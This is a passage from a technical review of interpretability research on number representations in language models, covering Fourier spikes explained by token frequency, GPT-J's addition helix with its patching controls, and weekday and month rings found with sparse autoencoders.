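Multiplication also makes the item order harder to choose. Modulo 113, the powers of 3 run through all the non-zero numbers (1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and so on), and in that order multiplying by 3 means moving one place along. A network could arrange the numbers on a perfect circle in this order, with 0 at the centre. A classical result about Gauss sums implies that a Fourier transform taken in numerical order would then give every frequency exactly 1/56 of the variance, so Fisher's test would not detect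 the circle.

*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) avoids this by arranging the numbers according to how they multiply. It covers the modulus 113 and three composite moduli (143, 154 and 165), for which some non-zero numbers have no multiplicative inverse. To separate incidental structure from reproducible behaviour, it compares spectra and shapes across seeds and moduli. Agreement across seeds rules out luck in a single run, but it doesn't replace an untrained baseline, because the period of 10 in an untrained digit-by-digit network would also reappear with every seed.

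## Number tokens: spectral spikes that token counts already contain

Networks trained on addition modulo 113 develop spikes at different frequencies with each random seed, whereas in language models trained on ordinary text, the spikes for number tokens always appear at periods 2, 5 and 10. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found these spikes in GPT-2-XL and argued that the model uses them to add. In 2026, Fu and colleagues found the same spikes in the counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

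### Spikes and addition in GPT-2-XL

GPT-2-XL has a single token for every integer from 0 to 520. After Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260, it answered 99.7% of unseen sums correctly. A Fourier transform along the model's 521 number embeddings had outliers at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. They also converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into logits, one for each possible answer, and found outliers at about the same periods. They concluded that low-frequency components approximate the answer and high-frequency components determine details such as whether it is even.

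The spikes in the logits need a baseline of their own. Let W be the matrix that turns a layer's output h into logits, with one row per number. The Fourier coefficient of the logits at frequency k is $F_k(W)\cdot h$. If h is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance σ², the expected power is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert F_k(W)\cdot h\rvert^2=\sigma^2\sum_j\bigl|F_k^{(j)}(W)\bigr|^2=\sigma^2P_k(W)$$

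Random vectors therefore reproduce the spectrum of W on average. GPT-2 models use the same matrix for input embeddings and output logits, so even a layer whose output was random noise would show spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Noise would not explain why the MLP layers also had strong low-frequency components while the attention layers did not, because noise would give both types of layer the same expected spectrum.

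Zhou and colleagues then filtered out either slow waves, with fewer than 50 cycles across the number range, or fast waves, with 50 or more. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78%, and removing them from both the attention and MLP layers cut it to 27%. Removing the slow waves from the MLP layers cut it to 36%. Removing slow waves from attention or fast waves from the MLPs lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points each. This is good evidence that the two kinds of layer have different roles, but the filter removes every fast wave, not only the spikes. If the fast waves were removed from a lookup table whose logits form one sharp peak at the right answer, the next number up would score 94% as high as the right one. A little noise would then produce small errors without any special role for period 10.

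GPT-2-XL trained on the same sums from random weights reached 94% accuracy, and its number embeddings had no fast outliers. The smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% when it started with pretrained embeddings and kept them fixed. Pretrained embeddings therefore contain something that helps with addition, but the contrast doesn't show that pretraining taught the model periodic structure for arithmetic. The addition data paired all the numbers from 0 to 260, so each number appeared about equally often in the questions. In ordinary text, round numbers appear much more often than nearby numbers, which could by itself explain why only the pretrained embeddings have spikes.

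### Why number counts have decimal periods

Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted 1.7 million numbers in a 100-million-word corpus of British English. The number 100 occurred 14,819 times, compared with 881 for 99 and 429 for 101. People round to 100 when the exact value is unknown or unimportant, and use it as a benchmark, as in "nearly 100".

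Woodin and colleagues also fitted a regression to the counts of all numbers from 1 to a million, controlling for the numbers' size. Being a multiple of 10 had a coefficient of 2.45 on a natural-log scale, which multiplies a number's expected count by $e^{2.45}$, or about 12. Numbers with one non-zero digit followed by zeros, such as 300, were more common still. Being a multiple of 5 had almost no effect of its own, with a coefficient of 0.06, although separate effects raised the counts of numbers such as 25 and 50.

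A toy example shows how such counts produce spikes. Suppose that among the numbers 0 to 999, each multiple of 10 occurs twelve times and every other number once. The counts depend only on the last digit, and 2/9 of their variance falls at each of the periods 10, 5, 3⅓ and 2½, with the remaining 1/9 at period 2. This matches the average split for random digit vectors. If numbers ending in 5 are also somewhat more common, the variance rises at periods 5 and 2½ and falls at the other three. Making all even numbers more common raises it only at period 2.

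These patterns can enter the embeddings through the prediction task. Suppose the context shows that a number comes next but doesn't indicate which one. The best prediction is then each number's overall frequency $p_n$, so its logit must be close to $\log p_n$ plus a constant. Since the logit is the inner product of the model's internal state and the number's output embedding, the output embeddings must follow $\log p_n$ along the direction of that state, including any decimal periods. If the model uses the same embeddings for input, the input embeddings have these spikes too.

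### The same spikes with and without separable remainders

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in nine pretrained language models, including Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and in two older sets of word vectors. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) also reports consistent wave-like number representations across model families. All of these models learned from text written by people who favour round numbers, which weakens this agreement as evidence for a shared arithmetic mechanism.

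Fu and colleagues trained four models of their own on about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages to find out what else the models learn. A transformer and two modern recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, had just over 300 million parameters each. The fourth model, an older kind of recurrent network called an LSTM, had 232 million. Recurrent networks update a fixed-size memory as they read text. All four models used a tokenizer with one token for each integer from 0 to 999. The researchers divided each Fourier spectrum by its median so that they could compare spikes in embeddings of different sizes.

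They also trained linear probes to read n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from the embedding of n. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and perfect classification gives 100%:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

Every system in the following table had the spikes. Where Fu and colleagues tried two optimizers (methods of updating the weights), the table shows the better result.

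| System | κ for n mod 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 87% |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1% | 82% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 80% |
| word2vec (word vectors learned from nearby words) | 29.3% | 36% |
| PPMI (word vectors calculated from co-occurrence counts) | 27.1% | 34% |
| LSTM | About 0 | About 10% |
| Raw token counts | About 0 | About 10% |

The LSTM was trained with the AdamW optimizer. The transformer scored 72.1% with AdamW, so the gap under the same optimizer is about 72 points, not 85. That is still a large gap between two networks whose spectra both have the spikes.

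The right baseline for a κ score can be below chance. In GPT-2-XL, the probe for n mod 7 had a κ of −12.8%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 3.3%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. This is probably because neighbouring numbers have similar embeddings but never the same remainder, so a probe that treats a new number like its neighbours will be wrong more often than a guess. Smoothness on its own should push κ below zero, so it can't explain the transformer's 85.4%.

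Fu and colleagues also tested longer numbers, up to 999,999, by probing a middle layer at the last token. Llama-3-8B scored 99.1% for remainders modulo 10 and about zero modulo 7. The last token always contains the last digit, which is all a probe needs for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, although Fu and colleagues describe this as a harder test because the last token does not determine the whole number. An untrained network would probably pass those tests too, for the reason given earlier for numbers written digit by digit. A better test is a remainder that depends on the earlier tokens. Llama-3-8B failed modulo 7, but Fu and colleagues report that separability extends to remainders modulo 10,000. Those depend on four digits, and a Llama-3 number token holds at most three, so some information from earlier tokens reaches the last one.

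### What a spike says about class means

Fu and colleagues prove that spectral power and separability can come apart. Write each number as n = r + mT, where r is its remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T before it. A wave whose period divides T has the same value at all numbers with remainder r, so its Fourier coefficient depends only on the average embedding $\mu_r$ of that class. If T divides N, the coefficient for ℓ cycles per block is

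$$F_{\ell N/T}=\frac{\sqrt N}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\mu_r\,e^{-2\pi i\ell r/T}$$

Squaring these coefficients and adding them up for ℓ = 1 to T − 1 gives the total power at the harmonics of T. The transform preserves total squared length, so with μ as the average of all the embeddings,

$$\Phi_T=\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}P_{\ell N/T}=N\cdot\frac1T\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2$$

The power at the harmonics is therefore N times the scatter between the class means. (One remark in the paper inverts this relation, but the proof gives this form.) The harmonic power contains no information about the scatter within each class. The other frequencies give the total scatter within classes but not its directions, and a probe can succeed if that scatter lies in directions the probe can ignore.

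The counterexample places every number on a line, at

$$e(n)=Ar+Bm$$

where A and B are positive numbers. With A = 1 and B = T = 10, this is simply e(n) = n, the ordinary number line. A linear classifier can only cut the line into at most ten stretches and assign a different remainder to each. Within every stretch the remainders run 0, 1, 2, …, 9 in rotation, so about one number in ten matches. For the numbers 0 to 999, Fu and colleagues' bound is 10.9%. Stretching the line raises $\Phi_{10}$ without limit but leaves this bound unchanged.

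The number line has plenty of power at the harmonics of 10, but it doesn't have a spike. Away from those harmonics, the remainder term in e(n) contributes nothing, and the power is that of a straight line with slope B/T. At the harmonics, the block term contributes nothing. Working out both sums gives

$$P_k=\frac{N}{4\sin^2(\pi k/N)}\times\begin{cases}A^2&\text{at harmonics of }T\\(B/T)^2&\text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

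A harmonic therefore exceeds its neighbours by a factor of about $(TA/B)^2$. Fu and colleagues' proof requires B > (T − 1)A, which limits this factor to 1.23 for T = 10. The theorem as stated distinguishes power from separability, but its proof does not produce a prominent spike.

A small change to the argument does produce one. Numbers with the same remainder are B apart on the line, so a stretch of length L contains at most L/B + 1 of them. The whole line has length (N/T − 1)B + (T − 1)A. Adding up the T stretches gives

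$$\text{accuracy}\le\frac1T+\frac{(T-1)(1+A/B)}{N}$$

When A = 2B, the power at period 10 is about 400 times that of its neighbours, but no linear classifier of the numbers 0 to 999 can exceed 12.7% accuracy. The theorem's practical lesson therefore also applies to prominent spikes.

This works only if A and B lie along the same line. If they were vectors on independent axes, as Fu and colleagues' web summary describes them, a probe could ignore B's axis and read the remainder perfectly from A's.

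The theorem also states that without power at the harmonics, no linear probe can beat chance. This is true of probes fitted to all the numbers by least squares or logistic regression, because when balanced classes have equal means, the best fit under either method gives every embedding dimension a weight of zero. Other linear probes can beat chance. Suppose four even numbers are embedded on a line at 0, 0, 0 and 4, and four odd numbers are all embedded at 1. Both classes average 1, so $\Phi_2=0$, but a boundary at ½ classifies seven of the eight correctly.

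The LSTM shows the same separation in a trained network. It had more power at the harmonics of 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class scatter was about a hundred times smaller. The condition number of its within-class scatter, which compares the largest spread in any direction with the smallest, was 8,569. Fu and colleagues derive upper and lower limits on the scatter ratio that differ by a factor of T − 1 times the condition number. This factor is about 77,000 for the LSTM, so the spike is of very little use for predicting how well a probe will do. Adding residual connections, which let each layer's input bypass the layer, lowered the condition number to 1,048 and raised κ from about zero to 39% for n mod 10.

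### Training on altered text

The most informative experiments in the paper keep the transformer the same and change what it can learn from the text. One replaces every number with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers, so 100 is as common as before but appears where the original text had 7 or 843. Another replaces each text's sequence of numbers with one from elsewhere in the corpus, which preserves patterns among successive numbers but breaks their link to the surrounding words. The others leave the text unchanged and limit how many tokens, or how many numbers, the model can process together.

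| Change | κ for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers considered together | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers considered together | 53.0% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| Only 1 number considered at a time | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Number sequences swapped between texts | 28.8% |
| Every number resampled | About 0 |

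The spikes barely changed in any of these experiments. The last row shows that token frequency is enough to produce them but not enough for a successful probe, because after resampling, numbers have no characteristic contexts and differ only in frequency. A network trained on the resampled corpus is a stricter null model than an untrained network, because it keeps the architecture, the training process, the surrounding words and the frequency of every number.

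The separable remainders come from several sources. A model that never processes two numbers together still scores 45.0%, so the surrounding words must contain information about last digits. Swapping the number sequences removes that information and leaves a score of 28.8%, which must come from how numbers follow one another. These contributions can overlap, so the differences between rows don't divide the original 85.4% into separate shares.

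Resampling doesn't show that frequency is the only cause of spikes in the original model. Any model with well-separated remainders has class means that differ, and by the identity above, those differences produce power at the harmonics. None of the altered corpora tests whether co-occurrence is also enough to cause the spikes. That test would make all numbers equally common, keep each number's usual contexts as far as possible, and check whether the spikes remain.

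Fu and colleagues also trained the original and resampled models further on six-digit and nine-digit addition, and the original model learned faster. This is weak evidence that separable remainders help with arithmetic, because the resampled model's earlier training data never used numbers meaningfully, so it also lacked everything else a model learns about numbers from text.

### Spikes from arithmetic in other bases

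Training on addition can create spikes that don't come from token frequency, since randomly chosen problems don't favour round numbers. As described earlier, whole-number tokens gave inconsistent results, but numbers split into three-digit tokens gave sharp decimal peaks. In a direct comparison on six-digit addition, a tokenizer with three-digit tokens produced the spikes and successful probes, while one that made most numbers a single token produced neither. The network that Zhou and colleagues trained from random weights also had single-token numbers, so its lack of spikes doesn't show that a network needs pretraining to develop them.

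Fu and colleagues then wrote the addition problems in other bases. The model trained in base 10 learned perfectly separable remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and the model trained in base 15 learned them modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 are therefore not built into transformers.

The researchers explain the difference with the Chinese remainder theorem. Arithmetic modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and 5, and arithmetic modulo 15 splits into problems modulo 3 and 5. Arithmetic modulo 16 does not split this way because 16 is a power of 2. The explanation is plausible, but three bases are not enough to confirm it. In base 16, whether a sum is even still depends only on whether the last digits are even, so a network could have learned the remainder modulo 2 alone. If the explanation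 is right, bases 12 and 14 should behave like base 10, and bases 9 and 25 should behave like base 16.

### Which comparisons detect a frequency effect

Spikes that come entirely from token frequency would pass most of the tests described so far. In the toy example, period 10 has 22% of the variance, more than a hundred times the shuffled average, so a shuffled-order test would give the smallest possible p-value. Random vectors, untrained embeddings of whole-number tokens and autoregressive surrogates have no spikes, so the spike would stand out against those baselines too. Only the data-statistics baseline, which applies the same transform to the token counts, shows that the spike was already in the text.

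*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports probes that recover a number's value from its embedding. Accuracy was zero on both of its null models, random Gaussian vectors and randomly permuted embeddings. These controls are adequate for the claim that the exact value is recoverable, because frequency alone could not distinguish equally common numbers. They are inadequate for the paper's further remark that the embeddings have a sparse Fourier transform, since token counts can also have one.

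A researcher who can't retrain a model on resampled text could use a restricted shuffle. This would involve sorting the 1,000 numbers by how often they occur, dividing them into 50 groups of 20, and permuting the embeddings only within each group. If the embeddings reflect little more than frequency, the spike will be about as large after shuffling as before. If it shrinks, the embeddings contain periodic structure beyond frequency. The test is conservative because multiples of 10 tend to be about equally common, so they will often swap with each other, which preserves their last digit.

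Fu and colleagues tested only numbers and leave open whether weekdays and months can also show spikes without separable classes. *Context Staircase* (2026) found that counts of the tokens following each weekday can arrange the weekdays in a cycle. Those counts contain much more information than word frequency, which is a single number for each day. If the embeddings varied only with word frequency, along one direction, Fourier frequency 1 could have a large share of the variance, but the days would lie on a line rather than a ring.

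## The number helix in GPT-J: shuffled numbers and rival curves

Fu and colleagues found that token counts alone can produce the decimal spikes in number embeddings, so a spike is not evidence that a model uses it to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested directly whether a model uses the structure in its activations to add. They fitted a curve to the activations for the numbers 0 to 99, replaced the real activations with points from the curve, and measured how well the model could still add. They worked mainly with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model that solved 80.5% of their two-digit addition problems.

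### Fitting the helix and patching it in

The curve is a straight line combined with several circles, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix. It models the activation for the number a as

$$h_a\approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Linear regression finds the matrix C, which assigns each of the nine terms a direction in activation space. Only eight terms do any work, because the sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number. In the prompt, a comes before b, and GPT-J reads from left to right, so its activation at a doesn't depend on b. The regression therefore has 100 distinct points to fit.

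For the causal test, they ran the model on a problem a′ + b and replaced its activation at a′ with the fitted activation for a. If the fit preserves the information the model uses, the logit of the answer a + b should rise. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of problems and compared the helix with four alternatives: the real activation for a, its first nine principal components, the same circles without the line, and a polynomial with the nine terms a, a², …, a⁹. They repeated the comparison on five other tasks. The table gives the rise at each fit's best layer.

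| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| 1.5 × a, for even a | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

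On addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the real activation, compared with 74% for the principal components. This is a strong result because PCA leaves the smallest error of any fit confined to nine directions. The helix must therefore have lost more of the activation but kept more of what addition needs.

The helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation, and it tied with the polynomial on division. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that numbers may have further structure that the helix does not capture, but that GPT-J does use the helix for addition. As further evidence, they removed the helix's directions from the activation and found that this hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. Removing the top nine principal components instead would be a demanding comparison.

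The results for a mod 2 hardly distinguish between the fits. Parity changes 99 times from 0 to 99, but a polynomial with nine terms can cross zero at most nine times, so it captures less than 1% of the alternation's variance. The polynomial fit still scored 0.88, compared with 0.98 for the real activation. The measure counts any rise in the right answer's logit, even if the wrong answer's logit rises just as much, so most of the effect on this task is probably unrelated to parity.

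### A helix fitted to reordered numbers

A curve with nine terms might fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix after randomly reordering the numbers. Patching in this shuffled fit had no causal effect. They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the remaining 20%, and it still beat the principal components.

These two controls rule out overfitting. Under the p/(N − 1) formula, eight working terms should explain about 8% of the variance of 100 reordered numbers. The reordered fit therefore places every number close to the average, so patching it in gives the model almost no information about a. The helix fitted to the true order has an effect because the activations vary with the number in a way that the nine terms can describe.

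Neither control shows that this variation is periodic, because any smooth curve fits the true order better than a random order. The polynomial has no periodic terms, yet it raised the right answer's logit by 3.09. A smooth curve can also pass the split easily, for the same reason that a random walk passed most of the held-out-day test.

### The polynomial as a control for smoothness

The polynomial is the paper's closest thing to a smoothness-matched control. It can fit a slow trend but very little of a wave that repeats ten or more times between 0 and 99. A random walk shows how the helix and polynomial fits should compare if GPT-J's number activations were merely smooth.

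Let the walk x(t) run from t = 0 to t = 1, and take a curve q(t) with mean 0 and mean square 1. Write Q(t) for the integral of q from 0 to t, which is zero at both ends. Integration by parts turns the overlap between the curve and the walk into a sum over the walk's independent steps:

$$\int_0^1 q\,x\,dt=-\int_0^1 Q\,dx,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left(\int_0^1 q\,x\,dt\right)^2=\int_0^1 Q^2\,dt$$

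The expected variance of the walk about its own mean is 1/6, so the curve's share is $6\int Q^2\,dt$. For a straight line, $q=\sqrt{12}\,(t-\tfrac12)$ and the share is 60%. Legendre polynomials, which are polynomials at right angles to one another, extend this to all terms up to degree m:

$$\text{share}=\frac34\left(\frac43-\frac{1}{2m+1}-\frac{1}{2m+3}\right)$$

With m = 9, the share is 92%. The same method gives 82% for a line plus a circle that makes one turn over the whole walk, after allowing for the overlap between the line and the sine. Adding the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 brings the helix to about 83%. The polynomial should therefore fit a merely smooth sequence slightly better than the helix does.

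In GPT-J's addition, the helix had more than twice the polynomial's effect on the logits, which reverses their order by share of variance. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. Periods 2, 5 and 10 must account for it because they are all that the helix adds. The polynomial already contains the line and can reproduce the period-100 sine and cosine to within one part in 10,000.

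The polynomial's results across tasks fit this explanation. It matched the helix on dividing by 5 and rounding down, which requires only a rough idea of how large a is, but fell far behind on adding b or subtracting 23, which require the exact number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark show that knowing roughly how large each number is doesn't help much with exact sums. They fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, then added numbers by adding their positions along the line. This method solved fewer than 20% of problems with sums below 100, while GPT-J itself solved more than 80%. The numbers 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9, so an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of $28.9\times\sqrt{0.003}$, or about 1.6. Adding two positions and comparing the total with a third combines three such errors, for a typical error of about 2.7. If the errors are normally distributed,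 the result falls within half a unit of the right answer only about 14% of the time. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests a similar reason for a model to use short periods as well as long ones. The numbers 16, 17 and 18 are very close together on a circle of period 100, but a circle of period 2 puts 17 on the opposite side from the other two.

### The period-100 circle

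The evidence for the circle of period 100 is much weaker. Over the numbers 0 to 99 it makes exactly one turn, so it is the lowest frequency in the spectrum, where smooth data have most of their power anyway. Its sine also closely resembles a straight line. The covariance between a and the sine over N numbers is $-\tfrac12\cot(\pi/N)$, while their variances are $(N^2-1)/12$ and $\tfrac12$, so their correlation is

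$$r=-\frac{\tfrac12\cot(\pi/N)}{\sqrt{(N^2-1)/24}}\approx-0.78\quad\text{for }N=100$$

The square of this correlation is 0.61, the share of a straight line's variance found earlier at frequency 1. The shorter periods are nearly uncorrelated with the line. The correlation is −0.08 for the sine of period 10, −0.03 for the sine of period 5, and −0.02 for the cosine of period 2.

Leaving out the line made the addition results only slightly worse (7.21 against 6.83). Because of this overlap, however, the period-100 sine can largely replace the line in the fits, so the small difference doesn't mean that GPT-J hardly uses a linear representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the fitted directions of the helix were mostly at right angles to one another, with the notable exception of the line and the period-100 sine.

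Kantamneni and Tegmark say they are cautious about low frequencies, but they include period 100 because it has a large magnitude and because people write numbers in base 10. Their spectrum could not have singled out that period. They computed it over 360 numbers, in which a wave of period 100 completes 3.6 cycles, and a Fourier transform measures only whole numbers of cycles. The nearest periods it can measure are 90 and 120. The activations also change abruptly at 100, where three-digit numbers begin, and a jump like this adds power at low frequencies. In his blog post about the paper, Kantamneni mentions many low-frequency components in the spectrum besides the peaks at short periods.

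Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the curve is continuous. They fitted a line and a circle of period 100 to all the numbers that don't end in 3, then projected 3, 13, …, 93 into the fitted space. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95, for example. A random walk would pass this test too, and the test doesn't check whether 99 leads back to 0. On average, the distance between two numbers kept growing as their separation increased to 99, though more and more slowly, as it does in an open random walk. The helix includes a line, so it doesn't need to close, but its single turn could also be a smooth arc, as with the helix for atomic nuclei.

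They also examined how individual neurons raise or lower the logits of the 199 possible answers, 0 to 198, and were surprised that 200 was a common period. They suggest that this period might separate answers below 100 from those above. But a period of 200 is almost exactly the length of the range, so it again corresponds to the lowest frequency. Any gradual preference for larger or smaller answers would produce it.

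A longer range of numbers gives a better test. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for sums up to 200, a range in which a wave of period 100 completes two cycles. They tried every period from 1 to 150 and could reliably recover 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Smoothness would favour long periods in general, but it wouldn't pick out 100 over 90 or 110. When they transplanted the internal sum from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14. This suggests that part of the model's representation of a sum repeats every hundred.

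A researcher could isolate what the period-100 circle contributes in GPT-J by replacing its sine and cosine with a² and a³ and keeping the rest of the helix. On a random walk, a line plus these two terms explains 81% of the variance, and a line plus the circle explains 82%. If the patched model adds numbers equally well with either version, the circle is only one way of describing a bend in the activations.

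### Why one extra number removes a spike

The peak at period 2 was prominent when Kantamneni and Tegmark transformed 360 numbers and disappeared when they used 361. A wave of period 2 completes half a cycle per number, which makes 180 cycles over 360 numbers but 180.5 over 361. An odd number of items has no Fourier frequency at exactly one half, so the power has to spread over the frequencies on either side. If a wave falls a distance δ from the nearest whole number of cycles, that frequency retains a fraction of about

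$$\left(\frac{\sin\pi\delta}{\pi\delta}\right)^2$$

of the power it would have had with an exact match.

| Period | Cycles in 360 numbers | Power retained | Cycles in 361 numbers | Power retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 100% | 36.1 | 97% |
| 5 | 72 | 100% | 72.2 | 88% |
| 2 | 180 | 100% | 180.5 | 41% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 57% | 3.61 | 59% |

The alternation between even and odd numbers is as strong as before, but its peak in the power spectrum is less than half as high and has wider shoulders. In a plot of magnitudes, such as the paper's, the peak would fall to 64% of its height, which could hide a modest peak. The peaks at periods 5 and 10 barely change because both fall close to whole numbers of cycles.

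Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge this sensitivity as a limitation and treat the spectrum as preliminary. Their causal results don't depend on the spectrum, because regression can fit a wave of any period to any set of numbers. The safest number of items for a spectrum is a multiple of every period under test. The range 0 to 99 contains 100 numbers, which is a multiple of all four periods, and it avoids the jump at 100.

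### Later tests in the same models

Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching experiment in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the helix and the circles beat the other fits for most numbers of terms. They also claim that the models add by combining the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b at the last token, as in the Clock algorithm. The fit at that token was clearly weaker in Llama, and they couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) groups this account with other evidence that models use an algorithm, and contrasts it with work that attributes their arithmetic to heuristics.

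Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama that fall into groups by period and write the sum onto the matching circles. When they moved the activations along these circles, the model's answers changed as predicted, even for months, weekdays and hours, which they had not used to train the probes. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire, the company where much of this research took place, calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete" for that reason. An effect at that scale shows that the model can respond to these directions, but not how much it normally relies on them.

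Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried to improve the circles instead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about months with offsets of up to 95, and it answered 36.3% correctly. They then trained a small add-on to the model only to move the activations in layer 18 closer to perfect circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Accuracy rose to 73.3%. But when they copied only the sharpened circles into the original model, accuracy was 37.3%, no better than when they copied a random subspace of the same size. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement.

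The training therefore worked largely through changes outside the circles. This doesn't show that the original model ignores the circles, because its mistakes may arise after the addition. When the model named the wrong month in the experiments by Feucht and colleagues, its internal sum was still correct in 63% of the transplants. Cleaner inputs to the addition can't correct a mistake in converting a sum such as 30 into a month.

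Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared shapes for the activations at the equals sign in the same three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. They scored six shapes against a smooth baseline, a cubic polynomial, in 1,457 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing. A ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes steadily with the number, scored best in 1,208 combinations, a torus in 230 and a plain helix in only 2. Their plain helix has a single period, while the one Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J has four, so the two results contradict each other less than they seem to.

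The cubic is also a weak control for slow waves. It explains 81% of the variance of a random walk, while a single-turn helix explains 82%, and a ribbon adds two terms to that helix. With thousands of problems per comparison, even a small advantage can decide the result, so a smooth, open sequence with no cycle could be classified as a ribbon if the candidate period is as long as the whole range.

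Kumar and colleagues also removed the directions occupied by each shape and measured how much accuracy fell. The average drop on addition was 15.0 percentage points in GPT-J, 6.7 in Pythia and 2.0 in Llama, which agrees with the weaker result for Llama in the original paper.

These experiments don't settle whether GPT-J places the last digits on circles or has a separate vector for each digit. As in the untrained digit-by-digit network, ten unrelated digit vectors would have 5/9 of their variance at periods 2, 5 and 10, so the helix would beat the polynomial either way. GPT-J's mistakes also fit both accounts, since 74% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10 and so had the right last digit.

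A more selective reordering than shuffling all 100 numbers could distinguish the two. A researcher would scramble the last digits the same way in every group of ten, so that 3, 13 and 23 might become 7, 17 and 27. This keeps the slow trend and the vectors for the ten digits largely intact and destroys only the order of the digits. If the digits have no circular arrangement, the helix should on average fit the scrambled order about as well as the real one.

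## Weekdays and months: calendar order, word statistics and later controls

It remains open whether GPT-J's digits form a circle or are unrelated vectors. The same question arises for the days of the week, where researchers have run more of the controls that could answer it.

### How a search through clusters found the rings

Engels and colleagues found their rings without looking for weekdays in particular. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a model's activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Covering a circle takes many dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, so grouping the dictionary by similarity should bring them together. For layer 7 of GPT-2-small, they sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors into 1,000 clusters. They rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, ran PCA on the result and plotted the first four components.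 After looking at about 500 clusters, they had found rings for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century.

In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a simpler clustering method gave about 2,700 clusters. Inspection of about 2,000 of these found weekdays and months again, but no other clear case. When Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were given questions about dates, direct plots of the top two components of their activations showed the ring at many layers but not all.

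They also scored each cluster on whether it really needs two dimensions. Two coordinates that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, count as two separate features. The separability index therefore rotates the plane to the angle at which the two coordinates a and b have the least to do with each other, and records the mutual information that remains:

$$S=\min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b)$$

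A second score measures how many points fit inside a thin band around a line. Neither score uses the labels, so neither can detect calendar order. Seven tight clusters in random positions would also have a high S, because one coordinate would usually identify the day, and the day would roughly determine the other coordinate.

The width of the search does little to weaken the evidence for calendar order, though a search this wide can produce patterns by chance. The words that activate a cluster identify it as the weekday cluster whatever its shape, and the calendar fixes the expected order in advance. Searching more clusters therefore doesn't make a chance match more likely, but scoring more planes per cluster does. For weekdays, the chance of a match is 1 in 360 for each plane, or about 1.1% across the four planes that Engels and colleagues scored per cluster. For months, the chance across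 four planes is about 1 in 5 million. The width of the search matters more for the claim that models commonly store concepts on circles. Three rings among 500 clusters and two among 2,000 are weak support for that claim, and Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they didn't find more.

### What calendar order establishes

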